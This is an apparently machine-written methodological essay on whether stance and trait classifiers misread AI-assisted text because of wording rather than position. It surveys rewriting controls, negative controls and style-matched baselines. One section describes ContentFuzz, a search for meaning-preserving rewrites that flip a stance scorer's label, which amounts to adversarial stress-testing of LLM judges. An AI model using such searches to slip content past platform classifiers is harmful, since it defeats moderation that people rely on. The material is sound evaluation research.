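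| Topic | Original post | Rewrite | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climate change | Mocks alarm about cracking ice, with #climatechangehoax | Reports thinning Arctic ice as alarming, with #ClimateAction | 0.207 to 0.974 |
| Hillary Clinton | Asks if the country is desperate enough to consider a woman over 60 | Praises the experience and resilience of such a leader | 0.035 to 0.985 |
| Atheism | Says that Jesus "wasn't real" | Says that his impact on history is undeniable, whether or not you believe in his divinity | 0.757 to 0.108 |
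| Atheism | Fears that all the questions about becoming a vicar may come true | Has half come to believe it, and asks for prayers | 0.231 to 0.061 |
| Hillary Clinton | Asks her to stop sending emails, but will still vote for her | Makes the same request and looks forward to voting for her | 0.718 to 0.984 |

In the climate post, Ministral-3-8B-Instruct-2512, a small model from the French company Mistral, took the author's sarcasm literally and replaced a hashtag describing climate change as a hoax with one calling for action. This reversal is enough to explain why the score rose, without any effect of style. In another published pair, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct turned a post with the hashtag #AbortionIsMurder into one with #ProChoice, despite the instruction to keep the user's meaning.

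The rewrite removed the position from the post about Jesus but did not reverse it. The original denies that he existed, while the rewrite leaves open whether he was divine, and neither directly addresses whether there is a God. A human reader might well label the rewrite "no stance". The scorer has only two averages and no such label, so it gives a respectful post about Jesus a score that looks like firm opposition to atheism.

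The vicar's post hardly changes its position. Neither version mentions atheism, and in both the author is a Christian joking nervously about a possible vocation. The rewrite is a little more devout, which could justify a slightly lower score. But the main analysis counts the 0.17 fall as movement against atheism, and few readers would say the author had become more opposed to it.

Rewriting the post about Clinton's emails raised its log-odds by about 3.2. The rewrite sounds more enthusiastic, but both versions are from someone who likes her and intends to vote for her. A shift of that size would have moved the climate post, a typical opposing post, from −1.3 to about 1.8. That corresponds to a score of 0.86, well above 0.5. The two posts concern different topics and different models rewrote them, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

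The published pairs are illustrations and don't show how common each kind of change was. Of the opposing posts on feminism that gemma-3-12b-it appeared to flip, anywhere from a minority to nearly all could be real reversals.

### Finding the scorer's zero

A researcher could estimate the effect of assistant style by having an assistant rewrite a set of posts, asking people to confirm that each position is unchanged, and averaging the change in log-odds on each topic. Subtracting that average from the change for other rewrites on the same topic would give a better estimate of their real slant.

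The Twitter collection contains suitable material for five of its six topics. About a quarter of Mohammad and colleagues' 4,163 posts support neither side, usually because the post gives no clue to the author's stance. Tsirtsis and colleagues left these posts out. If rewriting moved their scores towards "in favour" of feminism, and readers still found no stance in the rewritten posts, something other than a change of position would have to explain the shift. Readers are needed because a model may add an opinion to a post that had none.

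Human labels for the rewrites would show how many posts really changed sides. The feminism sample contains 200 opposing posts. If people labelled one randomly chosen rewrite of each, the margin of error for the true flip rate would be about 7 percentage points, small enough to tell 60% from 20%. Tsirtsis and colleagues recommend involving human participants because the scorer may make errors.

A small experiment shows that such labels can separate the two kinds of error. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write 100 short arguments on the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", 20 for each of five stances from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". GPT-5.4 then labelled the stance of each argument without being shown the intended one. Nine people also labelled the arguments, and their majority label served as the reference.

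When GPT-5.4 had to express "agree", the human majority read all 20 arguments as disagreeing with the proposition. The model had reversed the position while writing, so better scoring could not have fixed the error. When it had to express "disagree", people read the arguments as "disagree", but GPT-5.4 consistently labelled them "disagree strongly", so the error was in the scoring. The neutral stance produced both kinds of error: 5 of the 20 arguments favoured one side as written, and in 13 cases the error arose when GPT-5.4 scored the argument.

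The human labels cover only one proposition, and it was an unusual one. Across 112 propositions, Liu and colleagues found that only 1.8% of GPT-5.4's results ended on the opposite side from the intended stance. GPT-5.4 also wrote these arguments from scratch, with no human post to preserve. But without the human labels, reversed arguments could not have been told apart from misread ones, because in both cases the final label differs from the intended stance. The flips on feminism have no such labels, so they could be reversals or misreadings.

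## Rewrites that change a writer's predicted age and moral values

Human labels can distinguish a text that was misread from one whose stance was reversed. Another way to expose a scorer's errors is to have it estimate something a rewrite cannot change, such as the writer's age. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports that after language models polished texts by people of known age, classifiers tended to guess that the writers were older. The classifiers also attributed stronger moral concerns to the writers after a rewrite, a result that is closer to a shift in stance and harder to interpret.

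### The authors, the models and the classifiers

The texts come from existing collections that pair people's words with separately gathered facts about them. For age, gender and political party, Sourati and colleagues used floor speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, with about 4,000 words from each. They balanced the sample on all three traits, using four age groups that ranged from 27 to 40 up to over 70.

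The texts for moral values were Facebook posts by people who had also answered a questionnaire about five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. A split at the median classed each person as high or low on each concern. The texts for personality were student essays, and those for empathy were reactions to news stories.

GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote the texts. The twelve instructions were ordinary requests, such as to rephrase a text, correct its grammar, or make it clearer, more concise or more formal. Several told the model to preserve the meaning, but none asked it to preserve the author's voice. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and the version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026 adds no newer ones. These effects could be much larger or smaller with current assistants.

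Sourati and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on word frequencies or embeddings from the original texts only. Each classifier then predicted the traits of authors outside its training data, once from the original text and once from the rewrite. The researchers repeated the training over many runs, each with a different random split of the data.

### What an effect of 1.09 means

The classifiers became less accurate after rewriting, and their guesses also leaned in particular directions:

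| Trait | Texts | Guesses moved towards | Effect size (d) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | Speeches in Congress | Older | 1.09 |
| Party | Speeches in Congress | Democrat | 1.35 |
| Gender | Speeches in Congress | Male | 0.37 |
| Moral concerns | Facebook posts | Stronger | 0.61 |
| Empathy | Reactions to news | Lower | 0.35 |
| Extraversion | Student essays | Lower | 0.52 |

The effect size (d) of 1.09 for age is based on counts of changed guesses, not on years. For each run, Sourati and colleagues counted how many guesses moved to an older group after rewriting and how many moved to a younger one. They divided the average difference between these two counts by a standard deviation. If a typical run moved 12 speakers to an older group and 4 to a younger one, and such counts had a standard deviation of 7.3 across runs, d would be (12 − 4) / 7.3, or about 1.1. Moving three speakers to an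 older group and one to a younger one would give about the same d if the standard deviation were 1.8.

The choice of standard deviation matters here too. Sourati and colleagues presumably divided by the standard deviation of the counts, but many researchers would divide by the standard deviation of the differences, which would give 0.69 for age and 0.38 for moral concerns, based on the reported t-tests. Their 95% confidence interval for age, 0.94 to 1.24, is also narrower than it would be for a new group of speakers, because every run uses the same 710 people.

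It isn't entirely clear which models the two figures describe. They accompany a chart of GPT-3.5's rewrites, but that chart covers 364 runs for age, while the test behind the 1.09 covers 598. The figure for moral concerns has a similar mismatch. Both figures may therefore combine results from GPT-3.5 and one or both of the other models. Sourati and colleagues report that the shifts were consistent across all three models.

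Rewriting might produce the age shift just by making the classifier's guesses more random. The chart counts only changes to guesses that were correct for the original text. Any change from the youngest group must be to an older one, and any change from the oldest group must be to a younger one. If the classifier was right about more young speakers than old ones, random changes alone would produce more shifts to older groups than to younger ones.

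A second measure counts against the explanation that the rewrites scrambled the classifier's guesses. Sourati and colleagues compared how often the classifier chose its most and least popular age groups. Scrambled guesses should be spread more evenly, but guesses about GPT-3.5's rewrites were more concentrated in certain age groups than guesses about the originals (rank-biserial correlation 0.59, on a scale from −1 to 1). The rewrites therefore seem to have pushed the guesses toward particular age groups.

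### Age as a negative control

Rewriting a speech can't change the speaker's age, so age is a *negative control*, an outcome that the treatment cannot change. Any measured change in it is therefore error. Shopkeepers use the same logic when they test a recently moved scale with a one-kilogram brass weight. If the scale reads 1.2 kilograms, the move has disturbed the scale, because it can't have changed the brass.

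In the notation of the first section, *p* is the speaker's age, which a rewrite doesn't change, so p₁ equals p₀ for every speaker. The whole shift in predicted age is then an effect of the rewrite's wording, f(p₀, s₁) − f(p₀, s₀). "Wording" here includes small changes of content, such as cutting a remark about grandchildren, which removes a clue to age. Such remarks are probably too rare to explain most of the shift, but Sourati and colleagues didn't measure them separately.

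The age result shows that ordinary polishing can bias a text classifier in one direction, but not that it would bias a stance scorer as much. Sourati and colleagues point out that in a task like sentiment analysis, the answer is often explicit in the text, whereas traits like age leave only indirect traces in a person's style. An age classifier relies mostly on those traces, so a change of style is bound to affect its predictions. A judge model scoring stance can use an explicit statement when the text contains one, such as "the council should close Mill Street."

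The age classifiers were also weak, with an average F1 of 0.351 on the original speeches, compared with 0.244 for random guessing. Their average F1 fell to 0.260 on the rewrites. Rewriting can easily disrupt a classifier that relies on such faint cues. For both reasons, the age shift probably overstates how much the same rewriting would affect a good stance scorer.

### From age to moral values

The people who wrote the Facebook posts had already answered the questionnaire, so rewriting their posts could not change their moral values either. The shift towards stronger moral concerns is as much an error in predicting the writers' traits as the shift in age. But unlike age, moral concern can be expressed in a text, and a rewrite can add to it, so the error could have arisen in the rewriting or in the scoring.

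Suppose somebody posts "dropped soup off at grans, roads are a joke lol", and an assistant could produce either of these rewrites:

| Rewrite | Moral content |
| --- | --- |
| "I delivered soup to my grandmother today. The roads are in terrible condition." | Same as the original |
| "I delivered soup to my grandmother today, because caring for family comes first." | The assistant has added a principle |

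If a classifier rates the first rewrite higher on care than the original, the difference comes from style. A higher care score for the second rewrite is correct for the text, because that rewrite changed the position the text expresses. It did not change the author's attitude, and the author may never have held that principle.

The age result makes the first kind of error more likely, because it shows that the same models and instructions can mislead the same kinds of classifiers. But Sourati and colleagues trained the age classifiers on speeches in Congress and the moral classifiers on Facebook posts, so the polishing may disturb one set much more than the other. The age effect also can't be subtracted from the moral effect, because each *d* is in units of its own spread between runs.

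The rewritten Facebook posts show signs of both kinds of change. With GPT-3.5, swear words almost disappeared and conversational words such as "yeah" became much rarer, which is mostly a change of style. Words about social life and positive emotion became more common, and some of these could carry moral content. Care was the only moral concern that classifiers predicted better from the rewrites than from the originals. Sourati and colleagues suggest this may be because training models to be helpful and harmless leads them to preserve or strengthen language about care.

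After a rewrite, classifiers predicted empathic concern less often for people reacting to news stories (d = 0.35), but predicted a concern for care more often for Facebook users. If the models generally added caring language, one might expect both to increase. The models may have added warmth to casual posts and removed it from emotional reactions, or at least one of the two classifiers may have been responding to wording that has little to do with compassion.

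Across the whole study, 87% of the embedding similarities between originals and rewrites were above 0.95, but this is only weak evidence that the content stayed the same. Four of the researchers also rated the similarity of 20 originals to their rewrites at 2.97 out of 3. Those texts were short stories from Reddit, so the ratings are little evidence that rewriting preserved the moral content of Facebook posts.

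### A better match: party and age in the same speeches

Sourati and colleagues don't present age as a control, but their data allow a closer comparison than the one between age and moral values, because party and age were guessed from the same speeches. The party guesses moved further than the age guesses, towards "Democrat". A Republican's rewritten speech could look Democratic because the model softened its politics, which would be a change of position, or because the model changed its style. In the original speeches, Republicans used more adverbs than Democrats, so an assistant that trimmed adverbs could make both parties' speeches look slightly more Democratic without changing any policy position.

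The same rewrites also made speakers look older and more often male, so at least part of the assistants' effect on these speeches was unrelated to politics. This makes it more plausible that style contributed to the party shift. The changes in predicted age and gender can't be used to estimate the size of that contribution, though, because wording that signals age may not signal party.

A study of stance could use a still closer control by asking the same scorer about a target that the texts never mention. For example, residents' letters about Mill Street take no position on school uniforms, whether or not an assistant helped write them. If the scorer rated the assisted letters as more in favour of uniforms than the unassisted ones, the difference would be an error by the scorer under examination, on the experiment's own texts. The researcher should first read a sample of the letters to check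 that no assistant had added anything about uniforms.

This kind of control is better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. With the similarity scorer that Tsirtsis and colleagues used, the same style could raise scores on street closures without changing scores on school uniforms. Testing several unrelated targets would therefore be more informative than testing one.

### Rewrites that someone has chosen because they flip the label

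A more direct test of a stance scorer is to reword a text without changing its position and see whether the label changes. He, Tang and Chen (2026) did this in *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Social Media*, using a program called ContentFuzz. They wanted to help people's posts reach readers who disagree with them, assuming that platforms use predicted stance to decide who sees a post. The program prompts a language model for rewrites that preserve the meaning and stops when one changes the scorer's label.

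They tested four scorers. BERT and RoBERTa are older language models that the researchers trained on labelled posts. The third was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a simple prompt, and the fourth was COLA, a system in which a language model plays several experts who discuss the post. These are the percentages of posts whose label the program managed to change, out of those that the scorer had labelled correctly:

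| Scorer | Tweets | *New York Times* debate texts | Chinese posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 56.3 | 88.3 | 91.0 |
| RoBERTa | 67.0 | 70.8 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 77.3 | 65.5 | 73.7 |
| COLA (sample of 100 posts) | 48.0 | 41.0 | 75.0 |

COLA had the lowest flip rate on both English collections, and the simply prompted Gemini model had the highest on tweets, although He and colleagues describe it as the most robust of the four scorers. None of the scorers was very accurate even before the rewriting. The Gemini model labelled only 52 to 58% of the original posts correctly, depending on the collection. Stronger judge models, which this experiment didn't include, may be harder to mislead.

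The flips count as scoring errors only if the rewrites kept the original position. He and colleagues checked this mainly with another kind of model, which estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another. It flagged contradictions in about 1% of pairs across all the successful rewrites. For tweets, it flagged the original as contradicting the rewrite in 1.9% of pairs and the rewrite as contradicting the original in 4.3%. It classified only 67% of the tweet rewrites as implying everything in the original. A rewrite can fail this last test by omitting part of the original, possibly its stance.

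The published examples include clear errors and doubtful ones:

| Target | Rewrite | New label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feminist movement | Urges people to champion the movement | Against |
| NATO | Calls its dissolution "long overdue" | Neutral |
| 3D printing | Doubts that it will replace current manufacturing methods | For |
| Legalization of abortion | Laments the growing loss of young lives | Neutral |

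The first three labels are clearly wrong. The fourth is easier to defend, because the rewrite never mentions abortion and a reader who hadn't seen the original might also find no stance. He, his colleagues and two outside researchers read all of the published examples and agreed that the rewrites kept the core meaning. He and his colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask people whether the rewrites as a whole kept the stance.

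### The worst rewrite and the average rewrite

Even if every flip in that experiment were a scoring error, a flip rate of 90% would not mean that ordinary AI help changes the labels of 90% of posts. ContentFuzz reports the result of a search, in which one success is enough. Suppose that an ordinary rewrite has a 5% chance of flipping a post's label, and that a program tries 50 independent rewrites. The chance that at least one of them works is

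1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

Real rewrites of the same post are not independent, and some posts are much easier to flip than others, so the calculation can't recover the ordinary rate from the published one. It only shows how far apart the two can be.

Most people who use an assistant to tidy a letter take the first or second version that sounds right. They don't search for one that the council's software will misread. A study of AI-assisted writing should therefore measure the average effect over the rewrites that people use.

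The direction of label changes matters as well as their number. A search for rewrites that mislead a classifier can flip supporting and opposing posts equally often, while ordinary assistant style may change fewer labels but do more damage to an experiment by pushing them mostly one way. The age guesses shifted mostly in one direction, although nobody had chosen the rewrites to mislead the classifiers.

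ContentFuzz is partly relevant to ordinary use because its instructions to the rewriting model resemble a normal request to improve the flow with minimal edits and keep the author's stance, tone and style. It differs from ordinary use in selecting among the rewrites afterwards. In a test on 200 tweets with RoBERTa as the scorer, half of the successful searches for a changed label needed at most two rounds of rewriting. Researchers could estimate how often that assistant's rewrites change the scorer's label by recording the label of only the first rewrite of each post, before any selection. Human readers would still have to confirm that those first rewrites kept the posts' original positions.

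### When passages become slogans

In *Slogans or Stance?*, Gong and Sun (2026) deliberately changed the style of their texts and measured the average effect. The texts were 80 speeches by leaders of Chinese state-owned companies, and they wanted to measure "entrepreneurial spirit", including attitudes to innovation and competition. Such speeches mix accounts of actual decisions with stock political phrases. Gong and Sun think a good score should respond to the decisions and discount the phrases.

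They took 50 passages that Qwen3.5, a model with nine billion parameters, had labelled as substantive. The same model rewrote each passage in the style of a slogan, with an instruction to keep its claim, and the researchers scored the new versions. "Retention" is the new score divided by the old one, averaged over the passages:

| Scorer | Average score before | Average score after | Retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
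| Word list | 0.020 | 0.027 | 1.55 |
| Qwen3.5, raw score | 0.749 | 0.623 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5, adjusted for slogans | 0.590 | 0.453 | 0.69 |

The same 50 rewrites raised the word-list score and lowered the Qwen3.5 score. The word list counted more terms like "innovation" because slogans are full of them. Qwen3.5 was told to look for specific actions, figures and trade-offs, and it found fewer of these. A researcher who used only one scorer would conclude that the rewrites had made the speeches more or less entrepreneurial, depending on the scorer.

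Retention somewhat exaggerates the changes because it averages the ratios of new to old scores. For example, if one passage's word-list score rises from 0.01 to 0.03 and another's falls from 0.03 to 0.024, the ratios are 3 and 0.8. They average 1.9, a 90% increase, but the average score rises only 35%, from 0.020 to 0.027. The average scores in the actual data imply a similar rise for the word list, and a fall of 17% rather than 25% for the raw model score.

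Gong and Sun want the score to drop when a passage turns into a slogan, and the rewrites may well have lost content along with plain wording, so it would be wrong to call that fall a style artefact. For example, a passage about the merger of 150 cement producers is hard to turn into a slogan without dropping the number. Gong and Sun report no check that the claims survived. The same model also selected, rewrote and scored the passages, so any quirk in how it classifies text as substantive could affect all three steps. A control set that the model reworded without making slogans would have shown how much rewriting alone changes the scores.

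Another analysis in the same study illustrates how hard it is to remove style after the fact. Gong and Sun compared speeches from the same company at two points in time and found that the model's scores differed more when the company's speaker had changed (d = 1.09, coincidentally the same as the age figure). They then used regression to remove whatever could be predicted from five measures of style, including sentence length, vocabulary variety and density of numbers. The effect fell to 0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that about half of the original effect is consistent with the speakers' personal style.

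However, one of those five measures, the use of numbers, overlaps with what the model was supposed to detect. The model's instructions list figures on how resources are allocated as one sign of a substantive passage, so a leader who describes more concrete decisions will also tend to use more numbers. Removing the effect of numbers from the scores removes some of that substance too, so the fall from 1.09 to 0.43 could overstate the role of style. It could also understate it, since five measures can't capture everything about how a person speaks.

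## Rewriting controls and style-matched baselines

Regression could not cleanly separate style from substance in the speeches by company leaders. The alternative is to rewrite the texts before scoring them, so that only one thing changes at a time. Researchers can do this in four ways:

| Design | Comparison | What the difference estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase control | A text and a rewording that takes the same position | The scorer's response to wording |
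| Style-matched baseline | AI-assisted texts and unassisted texts that a model has put into assistant style | The change of position |
| Hedge edit | A text with its hedges and the same text without them | The scorer's response to hedges alone |
| Double rewriting | A text that a model has changed in one respect and the same text changed back | The scorer's response to that one feature |

All four rely on changing one feature of a text and leaving the rest alone, which assistants don't do reliably. When asked to correct a student's grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the student's comparison of benefits and drawbacks.

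### Rewording with the position fixed

A *paraphrase control* is a text reworded without changing its position, to test whether the score changes. In the notation of the first section, it measures f(p₀, s′) − f(p₀, s₀), where s′ is the new wording. If the position stayed the same, any difference is scoring error.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, used such a control in an audit of simulated opinions. They collected 1,821 Reddit conversations about the DeepSeek, Claude and Llama models. GPT-5.2 read each conversation without one user's last message and predicted whether that user was negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (+1) about the model. A language model then revised the last message by somebody else in the thread, and GPT-5.2 predicted again. The average prediction started at 0.179 and moved as follows:

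| Revision of the other person's message | Average shift |
| --- | --- |
| Paraphrase | −0.007 |
| Clearer explanation | +0.031 |
| Added arguments | +0.080 |
| Replacement by a meme | +0.088 |

Paraphrasing barely moved the average, so rewriting alone can't explain the effect of added arguments. Three annotators also checked 540 revisions for whether they followed the instruction, suited the conversation and kept to the target. The difference was less clear for DeepSeek, where paraphrasing shifted predictions by −0.011 and adding arguments shifted them by only +0.029. A researcher should therefore run the paraphrase control separately for each target. The scores are also predictions about one user after a change to another user's message, so they don't show how accurately GPT-5.2 would identify the stance of a reworded text.

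An average change near zero can hide errors that cancel. If rewording turns ten "for" labels and ten "against" labels into "neutral", the average stays the same even though 20 more texts are labelled neutral. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) uses a breakdown that would reveal this. It tests models that check claims against evidence, using claims that a language model rewrote for everyday reasons, such as correcting the grammar, with an instruction to preserve the meaning. It reports the change in the estimated probability of support separately for claims that the evidence supports and claims that it refutes. A stance study could do the same for supporting and opposing texts. If both sides' scores rise, the scorer has the kind of constant slant that could affect the social media posts. If the two sides' scores move towards each other, the new wording makes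 positions harder to detect.

A scorer that labelled every text "neutral" would pass a paraphrase control, so the control also needs rewordings that *should* change the score. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) uses both kinds of rewording, starting from 239 policy statements from voting advice websites. Some rewrites keep the meaning, for instance by shifting the emphasis ("It is Mill Street that the council should close"), while others reverse it with a negation. The study examines which policies a model itself agrees with, but the same pairs would make a good test of a scorer.

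A rewriting control can show how writing assistants affect stance scores only if it rewords texts the way assistants do. A scorer may ignore synonyms and still react when "I think" disappears, so a mild paraphrase can make the scorer seem less sensitive to rewording than it is. A search for rewordings that flip the label, like the one by He and colleagues, exaggerates that sensitivity.

### Unassisted essays in assistant style

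A *style-matched baseline* is a comparison group of texts with the assistant's style but the positions of people who wrote alone. The researcher has an assistant restyle the unassisted essays without changing their positions, then scores the results. The restyled essays are the (p₀, s₁) texts that an ordinary experiment lacks.

Suppose that 1,000 people write an essay alone and another 1,000 write one with an assistant, and that the scorer reports these shares:

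| Essays | Positions | Style | Labelled neutral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unassisted | Unassisted writers' | Their own | 22% |
| Unassisted, then restyled | Unassisted writers' | Assistant | 31% |
| Assisted | Assisted writers' | Assistant | 34% |

The ordinary comparison shows a rise of 12 points, from 22% to 34%. Style accounts for 9 of those points (31 − 22), since restyling alone produces them. The other 3 points (34 − 31) are the effect of different positions. The first section's example also had 22% and 34%, but nobody there had changed position, so a style-matched baseline would have been 34%, with no remaining difference.

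The three-point estimate of the position effect is much less certain than the nine-point estimate of the restyling effect. The restyling estimate compares the same 1,000 essays before and after restyling, whereas the position estimate compares essays by different people. The position estimate has a 95% margin of error of about four points, so these data would be compatible with no change of position. The researcher would need about 1,900 essays per group to reduce that margin to three points.

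Scoring errors also shrink the measured position effect. Assume that the scorer correctly labels 90% of neutral essays, as in the first section, and that 20% of the unassisted essays are truly neutral. A score of 31% then means that the scorer labels about 16% of opinionated essays in assistant style as neutral. With those error rates, 34% measured neutrality corresponds to about 24% true neutrality, so a real rise of four points is measured as three.

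### When restyling changes positions

The split depends on the restyled essays keeping their positions, and a few failures can reverse it. The table below assumes that the scorer labels the altered essays correctly, and would also have labelled faithful versions of them correctly:

| What restyling did to the 1,000 essays | Score with all positions kept | Style | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
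| Kept every position | 31% | 9 points | 3 points |
| Removed the position from 40 essays | 27% | 5 points | 7 points |
| Gave a side to 30 neutral essays | 34% | 12 points | 0 points |

Human readers can check whether restyling changed an essay's position by comparing each original with its restyled version, without seeing the scores. Each essay whose position changed can shift the count of neutral labels by at most one. So if restyling changed the position of *a* percent of the essays, the position effect is between 3 − *a* and 3 + *a* percentage points, and the style effect is between 9 − *a* and 9 + *a*.

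If readers check 200 random pairs and find no altered positions, the true rate of alteration is probably below 3/200, or 1.5% (the usual 95% limit when a sample contains no cases). The position effect is then between 1.5 and 4.5 points, before sampling error. If they find four altered essays, the rate could be as high as about 4.5%, and the position effect could be anywhere from −1.5 to 7.5 points. These limits are cautious because alterations in opposite directions partly cancel, so readers can narrow them by recording the direction of each change.

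The limits depend on the readers' judgements, and people disagree about when a rewrite has changed a claim. Liao and colleagues had two doctoral students check what GPT-6-astra had done to 58 claims from computer science papers. The students agreed that the model had retracted 18 of the claims, and at least one of them said so for 28. An automated tracker had marked 46 as retracted. A researcher who wants a safe upper limit should count every essay that at least one reader flags.

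The instruction to the assistant matters at least as much. When Liao and colleagues asked three recent models only to polish a paragraph, the models retracted less than 1% of the writers' claims and softened 5 to 10%, as measured by the tracker. Softening rarely changes which side a text takes, but it could turn a firm position into a qualified one. "Polish this" is still a much safer instruction for restyling than "improve the argument".

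If an essay fails the check, the researcher should have the assistant restyle it again until the readers accept it, rather than discard it. The essays most likely to fail are probably those with delicate, qualified positions. Discarding them would make the baseline look more opinionated than the unassisted writers were, while the assisted group would still contain essays of that kind.

### Edited text and drafted text differ in style

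A restyled essay may not look like an AI-assisted one, even if it keeps every position intact. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compares 14 style features across five kinds of text. AI editing most affects lexical density, roughly the share of words that carry content, but this feature does little to distinguish AI-generated text from human writing. The style of AI-edited text is therefore not simply a milder form of the style of AI-generated text.

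Essays restyled by editing would thus be a poor match for those of the heavy users in the money experiment, which GPT-4o-mini had largely drafted. Some of the remaining three points could then come from the difference between edited and drafted prose. Having the assistant draft the baseline essays too would match the style better but preserve the writers' positions less well. If the assistant works from a list of each writer's reasons, it loses their reservations, and that loss probably contributed to the extreme paragraphs that Röttger and colleagues studied.

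One way around this is to restyle both groups. The restyled essays then need to resemble each other, but not necessarily the assistant's original texts. Suppose restyling moved the assisted essays from 34% to 35% neutral. The position effect would be 35 − 31 = 4 points, and the other eight points would be due to style. *Content vs. Form* (Kunievsky and Pertusi, 2026) uses this approach, though for grades rather than stance.

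### Ideas and expression in student essays

Kunievsky and Pertusi studied why American pupils from better-off families get higher marks for persuasive essays. In their data set of 20,759 essays from grades 6 to 12, pupils who were not eligible for federal assistance scored 0.67 points higher on a scale from 1 to 6. The gap could come from better arguments or better prose.

Kunievsky and Pertusi instructed GPT-4o to rewrite every essay at six levels of writing quality without changing the arguments. No human graded the rewrites, so they trained models on the human grades of the original essays and used the models to predict grades for the rewrites.

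A simplified version of their method uses only one rewrite per essay. Let H and L be the average scores of the better-off and poorer pupils' original essays, and H* and L* the averages after rewriting. Then

H − L = (H* − L*) + [(H − H*) − (L − L*)].

The first term is the gap that remains when all the essays are in one style, which Kunievsky and Pertusi attribute to content. The term in square brackets is the difference between the two groups in how much their own style raised or lowered their scores, relative to that common style. I leave out a further term, which covers differences in how graders treat the two groups.

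With the six levels of rewrite, content accounted for 69% of the gap, style for 26% and grading for 5%. When GPT-4o rewrote the same essays without a target level, content's share rose to 76% and style's fell to 18.5%. The split therefore depends partly on which style the researcher uses as the common one. The same would be true in a stance study, which should report the split for more than one restyling instruction.

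The equation holds for any rewriting, but its terms can be interpreted as content and style only if rewriting preserves the content and affects both groups' scores equally. Kunievsky and Pertusi tested the second condition by comparing rewrites at different levels. The largest change in predicted score from a low level to a high one was more than a point, but the change differed between the groups by only about a tenth as much. This is good evidence that the rewriting affected both groups similarly, and a researcher could run the same test on assisted and unassisted essays.

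Their evidence that the rewrites preserved the content is weaker. GPT-4o checked its own rewrites and rejected between 0.19% and 3.96% of them, depending on the level, with the highest rate at the most polished level. A model that changes a claim by mistake while rewriting may well fail to detect the change while checking. In one published sample, a pupil argues that students should design their own summer projects, and mentions that some people would leave this to teachers. The most polished rewrite adds that projects designed by teachers would offer a "structured opportunity" for learning. This gives the other side a slightly better argument than the pupil did, which would hardly affect a grade but could affect a stance scale that measures how open a text is to opposing views.

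The predicted grades are a further weakness, because the models were trained on human prose but scored prose written by GPT-4o. The models also had trouble separating ideas from expression. The style measures could explain about 98% of what the content measures could explain about the grades.

No published study seems to apply a style-matched baseline to stance in AI-assisted human text, although one could exist under another name. Röttger and colleagues came close by comparing each writer's own paragraph with an AI version. Their comparison lacked a version in assistant style that independent readers had checked against the original and found to express the same position.

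### Deleting only the hedges

Restyling changes many features at once, so a researcher can't tell which of them changed the score. To isolate the effect of hedges, the researcher can delete them from a text and keep every other word, or insert them into a text that has none.

The edit has to cover both groups. Suppose that deleting the hedges lowers neutrality from 34% to 30% among the assisted essays and from 22% to 20% among the unassisted essays. The gap between the groups falls from twelve points to ten, so hedges explain two points of it. Editing only the assisted essays would make hedges appear to explain four.

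Liao and colleagues carried out the most careful edit of this kind. They took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers written before ChatGPT and had 12 models revise each one so that it would "hold up under peer review". DeepSeek-V4-Flash then counted the unsupported qualifications, which are statements that limit or question a claim without any basis in the text that the model received. The authors' own paragraphs had 0.04 per 100 words. These are the rates for some of the models:

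| Model | Asked to polish | Asked to hold up under review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| GPT-6-astra | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The deletion experiment used rewrites in which four models had tried to answer a reviewer's likely concerns. Another model, Grok 4.7, cut only the unsupported qualifications from these rewrites. In 143 of the 144 resulting pairs, every word of the shorter version also appears in the longer one. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash rated both versions from 1 to 10. Without the qualifications, the overall score fell by 0.82 points (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.95) and the soundness score by 1.12.

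These scores measure the quality of a paragraph in a paper, not its stance. They show that judge models respond to qualifications, but they don't show how many stance labels would change to or from "neutral". The judges' instructions also encouraged this response by defining soundness partly as a match between the claims and the evidence in the paragraph.

Deleting the qualifications shortened the rewrites by about a fifth. The overall score fell by 0.41 in the third of pairs that lost the fewest words and by 1.24 in the third that lost the most. Heavier hedging may have raised scores more, but Liao and colleagues acknowledge that part of the drop may reflect lost content. A control that deleted the same number of other words would help separate these explanations.

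Some deletions may also have changed what the paragraphs claim. Two annotators checked 60 of the added qualifications against the full papers. They agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. Deleting a redundant qualification doesn't change the claim, but deleting a warranted one can leave the claim unqualified, which would be a change of position on a stance scale.

The result seems to conflict with *Style over Substance*, where adding hedges lowered judge models' ratings of papers, but the two experiments made different edits. *Style over Substance* hedged the wording of a confident text, whereas Liao and colleagues removed whole statements about what the results don't show. A judge model could easily give a lower rating to a text that says "may" and still give a higher one to a text that states a limitation explicitly. Researchers who report the effect of "hedges" should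 therefore list the exact words or clauses they changed.

Telling a model to write without hedges controls hedging much less precisely than deleting the hedges afterwards. Chang (2026), in *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections*, had GPT-6.1 Sol expand 25 short business drafts into reports. When the instructions added "Avoid defensive writing", a second model counted 7 defensive statements instead of 59, but 51 unsupported factual additions instead of 2. The experiment is small and no human checked the counts, but the increase in unsupported additions suggests that the instruction changed much more than the hedging.

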